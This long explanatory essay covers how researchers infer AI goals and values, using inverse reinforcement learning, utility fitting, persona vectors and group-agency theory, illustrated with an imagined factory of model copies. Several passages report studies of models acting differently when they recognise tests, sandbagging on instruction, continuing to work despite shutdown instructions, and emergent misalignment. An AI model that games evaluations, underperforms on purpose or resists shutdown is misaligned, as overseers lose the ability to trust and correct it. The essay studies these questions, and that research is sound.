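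A subtler ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose a copy gains 5 points whenever it puts an order on hold and loses 5 when it releases the order. Every held order eventually goes out, so (ignoring any discount for delay) the points add up to zero and the copy behaves exactly as it would without them. Someone who read this reward function might conclude that the copy enjoys holding orders back. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in general, behaviour in a single environment leaves adjustments of this kind undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

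Ambiguity about a system's goal is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an investigator does not need to find the true reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in the case at hand. But the investigator can rely on this only if they know how well the system pursues its goal.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

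Someone who loses at chess was probably trying to win. We can infer this only because we assume they lacked skill. If we assumed they played perfectly, we would infer that they wanted to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this point. It describes an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. We can observe only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

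At the factory, three very different pairs explain the same Friday:

| Explanation | Score for ordering on Friday | Expected score for waiting | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunter, which wants low prices | −200 | −189 | Takes the higher score | Waits |
| Contrary buyer, which wants high prices | +200 | +189 | Takes the lower score | Waits |
| Habit, with no goal | 0 | 0 | Holds back on Fridays whatever the scores | Waits |

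The contrary buyer is absurd, and most people would dismiss it because the bargain hunter is a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't justify this. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Take any pair that fits the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy.
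2. A planner that follows this policy regardless of reward, together with a reward of zero for everything, also fits. Writing it down takes only slightly more than writing down the policy.
3. The pair with no goal is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The contrary buyer's program is the bargain hunter's with two minus signs added, one in the reward function and one in the planner. This makes it only slightly longer, and in another programming language it might be the shorter of the two.

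Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct account of a person is considerably more complex than the pairs with no goal, because it must record which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture and may not hold for a purchasing program with few quirks, but the problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on it.

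Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so all the pairs of planner and goal make the same predictions. The choice between them matters when someone plans to change the agent or serve its goal. If engineers repaired the planner, the bargain hunter would keep saving money, while the contrary buyer would start paying as much as it could. Armstrong and Mindermann worry mainly about a machine that infers a person's wishes and then acts on them. Without assumptions about the person's rationality, it can't rule out that its actions are at least half as bad for that person as the worst it could do.

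### Assuming that others resemble us

People work out one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions, which are shared beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If a man sets his alarm for six and gets up at nine, his friends conclude that he wanted to get up and failed. They don't consider that he may have wanted to hear the alarm and stay in bed. They have overslept themselves and assume he is like them.

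This works imperfectly even between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. With a language model, the resemblance to people is itself in doubt. Suppose one of the factory's copies orders 1,000 bolts when it needs 100. If a person had done this, a manager would assume it was a typing slip, but the copy doesn't type by hand, and it might have been trying to avoid ordering again. Training on human writing could give a model some human patterns of error, so the comparison with people has some value, but an investigator should test it before relying on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* questions whether agents built on language models fit the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning, that a system acts optimally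 or makes only random errors.

If we can't assume that the system resembles us, we need other evidence to narrow down which goals it might have. Each kind of evidence depends on its own assumptions.

### New environments

An investigator who suspects that the copy chooses the cheapest supplier only because it is near can offer it a cheap supplier far away. Amin and Singh prove that an investigator who can choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a few such experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. Their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every experiment and that its reward function stays the same throughout.

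New environments can expose the plain habit, because a rule about Fridays gives bad results when prices rise. They can't expose the contrary buyer, whose two reversals cancel out in every environment. Nor can they expose a habit detailed enough to cover every situation in advance, though no real system could store a response to every situation without some shortcut.

Tests also reveal a system's goal only if it behaves as it would if nobody were watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual results about recovering goals no longer hold when a system can recognise an evaluation and testers can make only a limited number of observations. A copy that saves money only when it thinks the staff are testing it would appear to have saving money as a goal in every test it recognised. The staff can reduce this risk by making their experiments look like ordinary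 orders.

Experiments are more informative when the investigator already knows the goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how to recover an agent's beliefs by adjusting its situation until its preferred action changes. Suppose the staff know that a copy cares only about price, and that it expects bolts to cost either €180 or €210 on Monday. They gradually lower Friday's price and find that the copy stops waiting at €189. At that point the two options must be equally good, so if p is the probability it gives to €180:

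180p + 210(1 − p) = 189, which gives p = 0.7

If the copy also treats a weekend's wait as being as bad as paying €5 more, the same switch at €189 would mean that it expects to pay €184 on Monday, and p would be about 0.87. The staff can work out its beliefs if they know its goal, or its goal if they know its beliefs and its competence. If they know none of these, many combinations of the three can fit the result of one experiment.

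### Predicting behaviour in environments nobody has tried

Some environments are too dangerous or expensive to test a system in. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much a system's past behaviour can reveal about what it will do there. They generously assume that the system chooses whatever it expects to give the most utility, that it is right about the effects of its actions in the original environment, and that the investigator knows what that utility is. The investigator doesn't know the system's world model, which is its picture of what causes what.

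Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Call them A and B. In 40% of patients, blood pressure is at a particular level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the treatments affect the other 60% once their blood pressure has changed. The AI might therefore believe that:

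- A works for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug
- B works for anywhere between 20% and 80% of them

So A could be worse than B by up to 40 percentage points (40 − 80), or better by up to 80 (100 − 20). Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything seen so far. In one, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20%, so the AI would choose A. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%, so it would choose B. The investigator therefore can't rule out either choice.

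In general, an investigator can rule out an action only if some other action would be better on every world model that fits the data. This is easier when the new conditions were common in the old environment. If the success rates had been the same but more than two thirds of the original patients had been at that blood pressure, A would have been better even on the world model least favourable to it, so the investigator could have ruled out B.

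Bellot and colleagues prove further limits on what behaviour can show. Watching the system in more environments narrows the range of possible beliefs. But if the system learns that something has changed, and nobody can say how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. If the system is only roughly rational, the investigator can exclude an action only when it is worse by some margin. Behaviour also can't show whether a system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. It can narrow down how much harm the system believes its decisions cause, but not to a single figure.

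These limits are worst cases, because they count every world model that fits the data, however strange. An investigator can predict more if they have good reason to think the strange models are unlikely, but that reason has to come from something other than the behaviour.

### Training history

Knowing what a system's training rewarded gives evidence against goals that would have earned little reward. If training rewarded savings, a system that wanted expensive bolts and pursued them competently would have done badly, and training would probably have changed it.

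It doesn't rule out a proxy, meaning a goal that went along with the intended one during training. A copy trained on the approval of purchasing managers might want approval, or cheap orders, or invoices that look cheap. Bellot and colleagues add this possibility to the medical example. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts a patient as well in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' measure does. The AI might then rate A worse than B by up to 64 points, instead of 40. If nobody knows how closely the AI's idea matches the doctors' measure, the limit is 100 points, and nobody can predict from past behaviour which treatment the AI will choose.

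An investigator who uses training history must assume that the system acquired a goal close to the one it was trained for, and must say how close. A factory that rents its model may not even know what the training rewarded.

### Internal states

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two goals lead to the same action through different reasoning. Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only four tens could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She might want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens. If Alice were a program, an investigator could read the code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it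 was below half.

This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning stands for the chance of winning. A language model's internal activity has no labels, so an investigator has to find out what each pattern stands for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* used internal evidence to judge an agent's behaviour against what the agent seemed to believe about its surroundings. This can distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. If a copy pays too much because it has misread a price list, the overpayment isn't evidence against its having a goal of low prices.

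The contrary buyer raises a harder question about what an internal number means. Suppose researchers find one that rises with the price, and the copy always acts to make it fall. They could call the number "how good this is" and conclude that the copy chooses perversely, or call it "cost" and conclude that the copy is an ordinary bargain hunter. An interpretationist would prefer "cost", because something a system steadily works to reduce is a poor candidate for its goal. A representationalist might insist on "how good this is", but would need evidence besides the copy's choices, such as how other parts of the network use the number.

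### Stated assumptions about competence

An investigator can also state how well the system pursues its goals, for example that a copy shown two prices for the same bolts will choose the one that better serves its goal at least 95% of the time. This rules out the contrary buyer, and it also rules out the habit if the copy's choices follow the prices.

The assumption may be wrong. Suppose a supplier writes €1.200 for twelve hundred euros, and a copy always reads this as one euro twenty. The copy will keep buying from that supplier. A method that treats mistakes as random can't explain the repeated purchases as error, so it will conclude that the copy likes paying more. Everitt and colleagues' tests of separate abilities could reveal the misreading, but using them requires assuming that the copy was trying when tested.

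*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) notes that common assumptions used to settle on one reward function are hard to check without already knowing the true one. We have to make some such assumption, but if we state it, other people can see which conclusions depend on it and try a different one. This is harder when the assumption is an unspoken belief that the system is like us.

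### Two experiments at the factory

The staff can now choose experiments that separate their three explanations. The first needs a Friday when waiting costs more, so they ask the supplier to announce that a box of bolts will go up from €200 to €215 on Monday, and they make sure the copies see this. The bargain hunter orders at once. So does the contrary buyer, which takes the lower of its two scores, 200 and 215. A buyer acting out of habit still holds the order back.

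To tell the bargain hunter from the contrary buyer, the staff have to change the goal without changing how the copy chooses. They rewrite a copy's instructions so that its only aim is fast delivery. Then, on several Wednesdays, they offer it the same bolts at the same price from two suppliers, one that delivers in two days and one that takes nine, and they vary which supplier is faster.

| Explanation | Friday before a price rise | Wednesdays, told to get fast delivery |
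|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunter | Orders at once | Chooses the fast supplier |
| Contrary buyer | Orders at once | Chooses the slow supplier |
| Habit | Waits until Monday | Keeps to its usual supplier, which is the fast one about half the time |

The delivery experiment assumes that the copy adopts the new aim as written. But a copy told to be thrifty might want high prices because it reverses every aim it reads. It would then reverse the new aim too and want slow delivery, but because it also chooses the opposite of what it wants, it would pick the fast supplier. Its orders would always match the bargain hunter's until an engineer corrected only one of the two reversals.

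## Finding the values of language models

The staff could test for a goal of low prices because they already suspected it. Finding out what a language model values in general is harder, because it may have values that nobody intended or thought to look for. An investigator can study what the model writes about itself, what it chooses, and what happens inside the network.

### What a model writes about itself

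The simplest way to find out what a model values is to ask it. Suppose a copy at the factory answers that it values dealing honestly with suppliers. This would be weak evidence from a new employee, and it is weaker still from the copy, because people often write that they value honesty and the copy learned from their writing. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, and people expect a helpful assistant to call itself honest.

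*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for reports of pain. Claims about values are easier to check, because a value should affect what the system does.

Models' self-reports have often failed such checks. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes work by Gu and colleagues, who found large differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites a similar finding by Xu and colleagues that models often endorsed a position and then acted against it.

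A model's scores on personality and opinion tests written for people can change with the language of the test, the order of the questions or the format of the answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to measure a model's cultural values. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. They concluded that the survey method has significant limitations.

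Self-reports are still useful for deciding what to test. If a copy claims to value honesty, the staff can look for situations where honesty would cost the factory money.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Instead of asking a model to describe its values, researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes and work out the values from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Their method has four steps:

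1. Describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and ask which the model would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B".
2. Ask the same question several times (usually ten), then swap the two outcomes and ask again. This gives the proportion of answers that favour each outcome.
3. Choose which pairs to ask about next. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so a program concentrates on outcomes that seem close in value and that it has rarely compared.
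4. Fit a utility function to the answers, and check how well it predicts choices that were not used in the fitting.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which allows for some randomness. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ, with a variance σ² that measures how much it varies. The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then:

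P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.4 and a horse has −0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the averages is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. Fitting means adjusting the averages and variances of all 500 outcomes until the predicted proportions match the observed ones as closely as possible.

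The larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. A model that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x has cyclic preferences, which no utility function can represent. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems, which emerge as the models grow.

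Some of the values were disturbing. To compare different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a country, the researchers fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

In an invented example, a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 0 for American lives and 2.3 for Japanese ones. One Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, the same as e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. They also estimated that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The rates are less certain than the rankings, because small errors in the curves become large errors in the rates. In the example, raising b for Japanese lives by only 0.7 would double the rate to about twenty.

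The order of the options also affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better, which is good evidence for this interpretation. But a study that used only one order would record these ties as strong preferences.

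### Whether the preferences stay the same

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels, and in the middle of software engineering logs. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it gave nearly the same rankings each time. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that these changes don't affect what the model is doing when it chooses. They gave five models the same kinds of choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with the models' answers to a bare question.

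One experiment asked models to compare 15 countries on matters such as which had better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The researchers studied Meta's Llama 3.3 70B most closely:

| What changed | Comparisons in which preferences shifted significantly |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The randomness of the model's output | 8 of 150 (5%) |

In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering* across five tasks. The broad order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Chance would produce some of this gap, since the figure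 compares the extremes of five estimates, but the changes in rank are harder to explain by chance. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three tasks.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its estimate of what the user expected. Either way, a copy's answers to a bare question may not predict what it will choose while writing purchase orders. The bare question is also a setting, and in the experiment with 50 outcomes, the rankings it produced differed from the others more than those of any task except the Reddit post.

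Some inconsistency remains even when nothing about the question changes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that a model has one ranking and answers inconsistently only because of random error. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If it had a single ranking and the same amount of error for every outcome, it would choose x over z at least 80% of the time, so choosing x only 60% of the time would break this rule. Every model in the study broke it significantly, and the inconsistencies persisted with the wording and order of the options held fixed. A model that switches between several rankings would behave like this. The Thurstonian model can fit some of these violations because it allows more error for some outcomes than others, so a good fit doesn't prove that a language model has only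 one ranking.

Another test is whether a model still prefers an outcome after someone improves it. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that the harder test is whether the values extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, making each comparison 20 times. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

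The researchers counted how often the results never dipped as the versions improved:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a strict test, because one small dip counts as a failure. Still, the largest of the three models was not the most coherent, which casts doubt on the claim that coherence grows with scale. Every model did better when it reasoned before answering, so the factory staff should test the copies with the same amount of reasoning the copies use when placing orders.

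### Whether preferences motivate anything

A person who values something will usually give something up for it. An equivalent test is hard to design for a system without a body, since it doesn't get hungry or tired. Keeling and colleagues tried using a game in which a model chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. They instructed the model to maximise points, but also told it that choosing 3 would cause it pain of a stated intensity.

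Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ chose option 3 when the stated pain was mild and mostly switched once it passed a threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain at every level. The points and the pain existed only in the text, so the choices had no consequences for the models. The game gives some evidence that certain models represent how strongly pain motivates people, which they could have learned from human writing. Keeling and colleagues don't present it as a test of whether models can feel.

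Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted 94% of new choices on average. Then they asked each model for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which version had produced each one.

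| Comparison | How often the first entry won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Told to make a special effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" against told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could have done better, because they did when told to make an effort. Perhaps the sponsor's promise had no effect because it was fictional. The result for harmful outcomes counts against this, since fictional harm did make the work worse. But training may have taught the models to respond badly to harmful requests whether or not the harm is real.

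The fitted utilities therefore predict what a model will choose when asked, but they poorly predict how hard it will work. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues found something similar in 2026: models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. At the factory, a copy might reliably prefer one supplier in a questionnaire without working any harder on that supplier's orders.

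### Internal states and personas

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the fitted utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. This suggests that the models represent how much they favour an outcome. But, as with the Othello probes, researchers would have to intervene on this activity to show that it affects the models' choices.

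Other researchers have looked for the internal basis of a whole character. At any point in its work, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin describe research on persona vectors, which are directions in this space that correspond to traits of character. To find out how strongly a trait is present, an investigator measures how far the activity extends in that direction. With only two dimensions, activity of (3, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give:

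(3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) = 5

To find a direction for malice, an investigator can record the model's internal activity while it answers as a villain and while it answers as an ordinary assistant, then subtract the assistant average from the villain average. The investigator then tests the direction's effect by adding it to the model's activity during an ordinary conversation. If the model becomes more malicious and its abilities stay the same, the direction is probably part of what causes the malice.

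These directions help to explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models further on a narrow bad habit, such as writing code with security flaws. The models then behaved like a broadly evil character, even in conversations unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin's explanation is that a model can easily move along such directions to select a character that suits the context. If training on bad code moves the model towards a malicious character, its answers on other subjects will change too.

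This matters when looking for a model's values because it suggests that some dispositions come in groups. If the factory trained its copies to hide discounts from the accounts department, the staff would have reason to check whether the copies had also become less honest with suppliers. People tend to expect dishonesty in one area to go with dishonesty in others. This may be true of a model even if its mind isn't human-like, because it learned about villains from human writing, in which they usually have several vices.

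Beckmann and Butlin describe a view held by Marks and colleagues (2026), in which a language model learns to produce many characters from its original training text. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a chatbot, and the instructions at the start of a conversation then shape one of these characters into a helpful assistant. By default, the model works by predicting what this assistant would do. Anthropic's training follows the same idea by using a written constitution that describes Claude's character and values.

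A simplified calculation shows how a few bad examples could change the character. Suppose that a model at first gives odds of 99 to 1 that it should write as a careful assistant instead of a malicious one. A careful assistant would write flawed code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time, so each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

- Before training, the odds of malice are 1 to 99, or 1%.
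- After one example, they are 50 to 99, or about 34%.
- After two examples, they are 2,500 to 99, or about 96%.

This calculation illustrates why training on examples about code could change what the model writes about other subjects. The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform the calculation.

Trhlik and colleagues' results challenge the persona view. If post-training had selected one character with fixed values, those values shouldn't change so much between a school essay and a video blog. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly changes a model's style and leaves in place the mixture of values it learned from the text it was first trained on. A defender of the persona view could reply that the assistant was writing for someone else, as a speechwriter does, and that its own values hadn't changed. To decide between these explanations, researchers would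 have to test the assistant acting in its own role, such as when it decides whether to refuse a request.

### What the search for ape language went wrong on

Researchers have mistaken behaviour for evidence of a human capacity before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers took such moments as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas.

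The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But after recording every session and counting the signs, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a repeated request for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim kept making signs until he got the food.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in the studies of scheming available by mid-2025: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theories, and unjustified language about what models want or know. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. They treated this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but the model may just have been following instructions. In other experiments, researchers told models both to finish a task and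 to shut themselves down, and the models sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. If models are just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown experiments give no special reason to think they resist being shut down.

They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't tell us how the actor will behave at home.

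One reply is that everyday psychological terms, such as "wants" and "believes", still predict behaviour well. Keeling and Street argue that users can predict a chatbot's character much more easily with these terms than with a description of its hardware or training objective. The comparison with an actor supports using the terms, as long as we apply them to the character. The assistant is the character that most users deal with, so its apparent values matter even if nothing behind the character shares them. Some subjects, such as deception, are also impossible to study without these terms. Deceiving people means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so a researcher who refuses to ascribe beliefs can't say what they are testing for.

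This is a good defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing controls. The history of ape research supports both sides. Terrace also ascribed a goal to Nim when he gave the simpler explanation that Nim signed to get food. The earlier researchers went wrong by ascribing a more complicated capacity without checking whether a simpler one would predict the same signs.

### A test for honesty

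Suppose the staff want to check a copy's claim that it values dealing honestly with suppliers. A supplier has forgotten to charge for a €200 box of bolts. The copy's instructions tell it to keep costs down, so pointing out the error conflicts with its assigned goal. The staff can investigate in five steps:

1. Repeat the test. They give the same invoice to 20 fresh conversations. If the copy reports the error in 19 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation; if it does so in 11, they have learned very little.
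2. Reword it. They change the language and the order of the options, and put the error in an email, a spreadsheet and a chat with the supplier. The invoices should look ordinary, in case the copy behaves differently when it recognises a test.
3. Change the role, then the persona. They first replace the thrifty buyer with a production manager. Afterwards they use messages that push the assistant towards a hostile character.
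4. Compare words with costly choices. In separate conversations, they ask the copy what it would do about errors of €2, €200 and €2,000, then give it invoices with those errors. A copy that reports only small errors may value honesty a little, but one that reports errors of €150 and €250 and conceals one of €200 needs another explanation.
5. Look for an internal cause. A researcher with access to the weights finds activity that distinguishes honest replies from dishonest ones, and reduces it. If the copy then conceals more errors but still adds up invoices correctly, the activity probably contributes to its honesty. The copy's written reasoning can't replace this step, because Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models used a hint to answer a question but often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

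The staff also need a control, because a copy might report every error out of concern for accurate accounts rather than for suppliers. They could have a supplier ask whether a competitor has offered a lower price when none has. Falsely saying yes would save money and leave the accounts correct, so a copy that tells the truth is more likely to value honesty.

If the copy passes these tests, what the value belongs to depends on which changes it survives:

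| Pattern | What the staff may conclude |
|---|---|
| Honesty depends on the wording or the order of the options | The copy has shown no stable value |
| It survives rewording but ends when the instructions assign another role | It is a goal of the role, and belongs to the thread |
| It survives new roles and conversations but ends when the persona changes | It is a value of the persona across instances |
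| It survives changes of persona as well | It is a tendency of the model |

The second pattern is weaker than a full value because the preference lasts only as long as the instructions do. The third is most naturally called a value, because one lasting preference predicts choices in many situations, including those where acting on it requires giving something up. Whether the persona is also a mind is a separate question. A factory that rents its model can't carry out the fifth step, so it should claim only that the value predicts behaviour.

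Updating a model may change its values, even those well supported by evidence. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The staff would need to repeat their tests after any such change, even if the new version still described itself as honest.

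## Testing whether many agents act as one

The staff can test a single copy for thrift or honesty, but "it wants lower prices" may be a claim about all 300 copies together. If so, they need to know whether the copies form a group agent, meaning a collection of agents whose joint behaviour we can predict well by treating the collection as one agent with its own goal.

Philosophers worked out this idea for human institutions. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives firms, courts, churches and states as examples. According to List, an agent has to meet at least three conditions:

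- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

A group can meet these conditions without having its own brain. A firm might keep its beliefs in its accounts and its goals in a budget, and the ordering system might keep both on the notice board.

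One objection is that talk of a group's goals is only shorthand, so "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means that its managers and shareholders intend this. List replies that to explain the behaviour of firms and states, economists and political scientists need to treat them as agents. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has the property, the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in gravity.

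This argument applies only to groups we can't explain in other ways. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and List also excludes many groups that cooperate. When workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they share an intention. Members of a group agent may also disagree deeply about what it should do. The staff therefore can't determine whether the copies form a group agent by checking whether they agree or help one another.

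### How coherent members can form an incoherent group

A group of agents can hold contradictory views even when each agent's own views are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates this with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

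| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma.

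Preferences can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that three of the factory's copies rank three suppliers:

- Copy 1 prefers Alder to Birch, and Birch to Cedar.
- Copy 2 prefers Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder.
- Copy 3 prefers Cedar to Alder, and Alder to Birch.

By two votes to one, the copies prefer Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder. The group's preferences are cyclic, although no single copy's are. If the copies vote on Alder and Birch first and then compare the winner with Cedar, they end up with Cedar. If they start with Birch and Cedar, they end up with Alder. An investigator who saw only the final choices might think the group's goal had changed, although only the order of the votes had changed.

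Other voting rules don't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like the court's if it also does all of the following:

- It accepts any combination of views, provided that each member's views are consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles every question by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that question.

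The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a related theorem in 1951 about rankings of three or more options. To be coherent, a group therefore has to give up one of these conditions, often the last. A court can do this by voting on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, then applying the law to those two results to decide whether the defendant is liable.

This solution can give a group a view that none of its members holds. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable.

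| | Is the danger serious? | Does the protection work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees vote on each of the three reasons and derive the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise, although every employee opposes doing so. An investigator who had asked each employee about the pay rise would have predicted the wrong decision. To predict the right one, the investigator would need to know what the employees thought about the reasons and which procedure the company used.

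Pettit argues that groups with a purpose will sooner or later meet a question that their earlier decisions have already answered, even if they vote on one question at a time. They must then choose whether to follow their members' current opinions and risk contradicting themselves, or stay consistent and risk overruling everybody. He thinks groups that choose consistency deserve recognition as agents in their own right.

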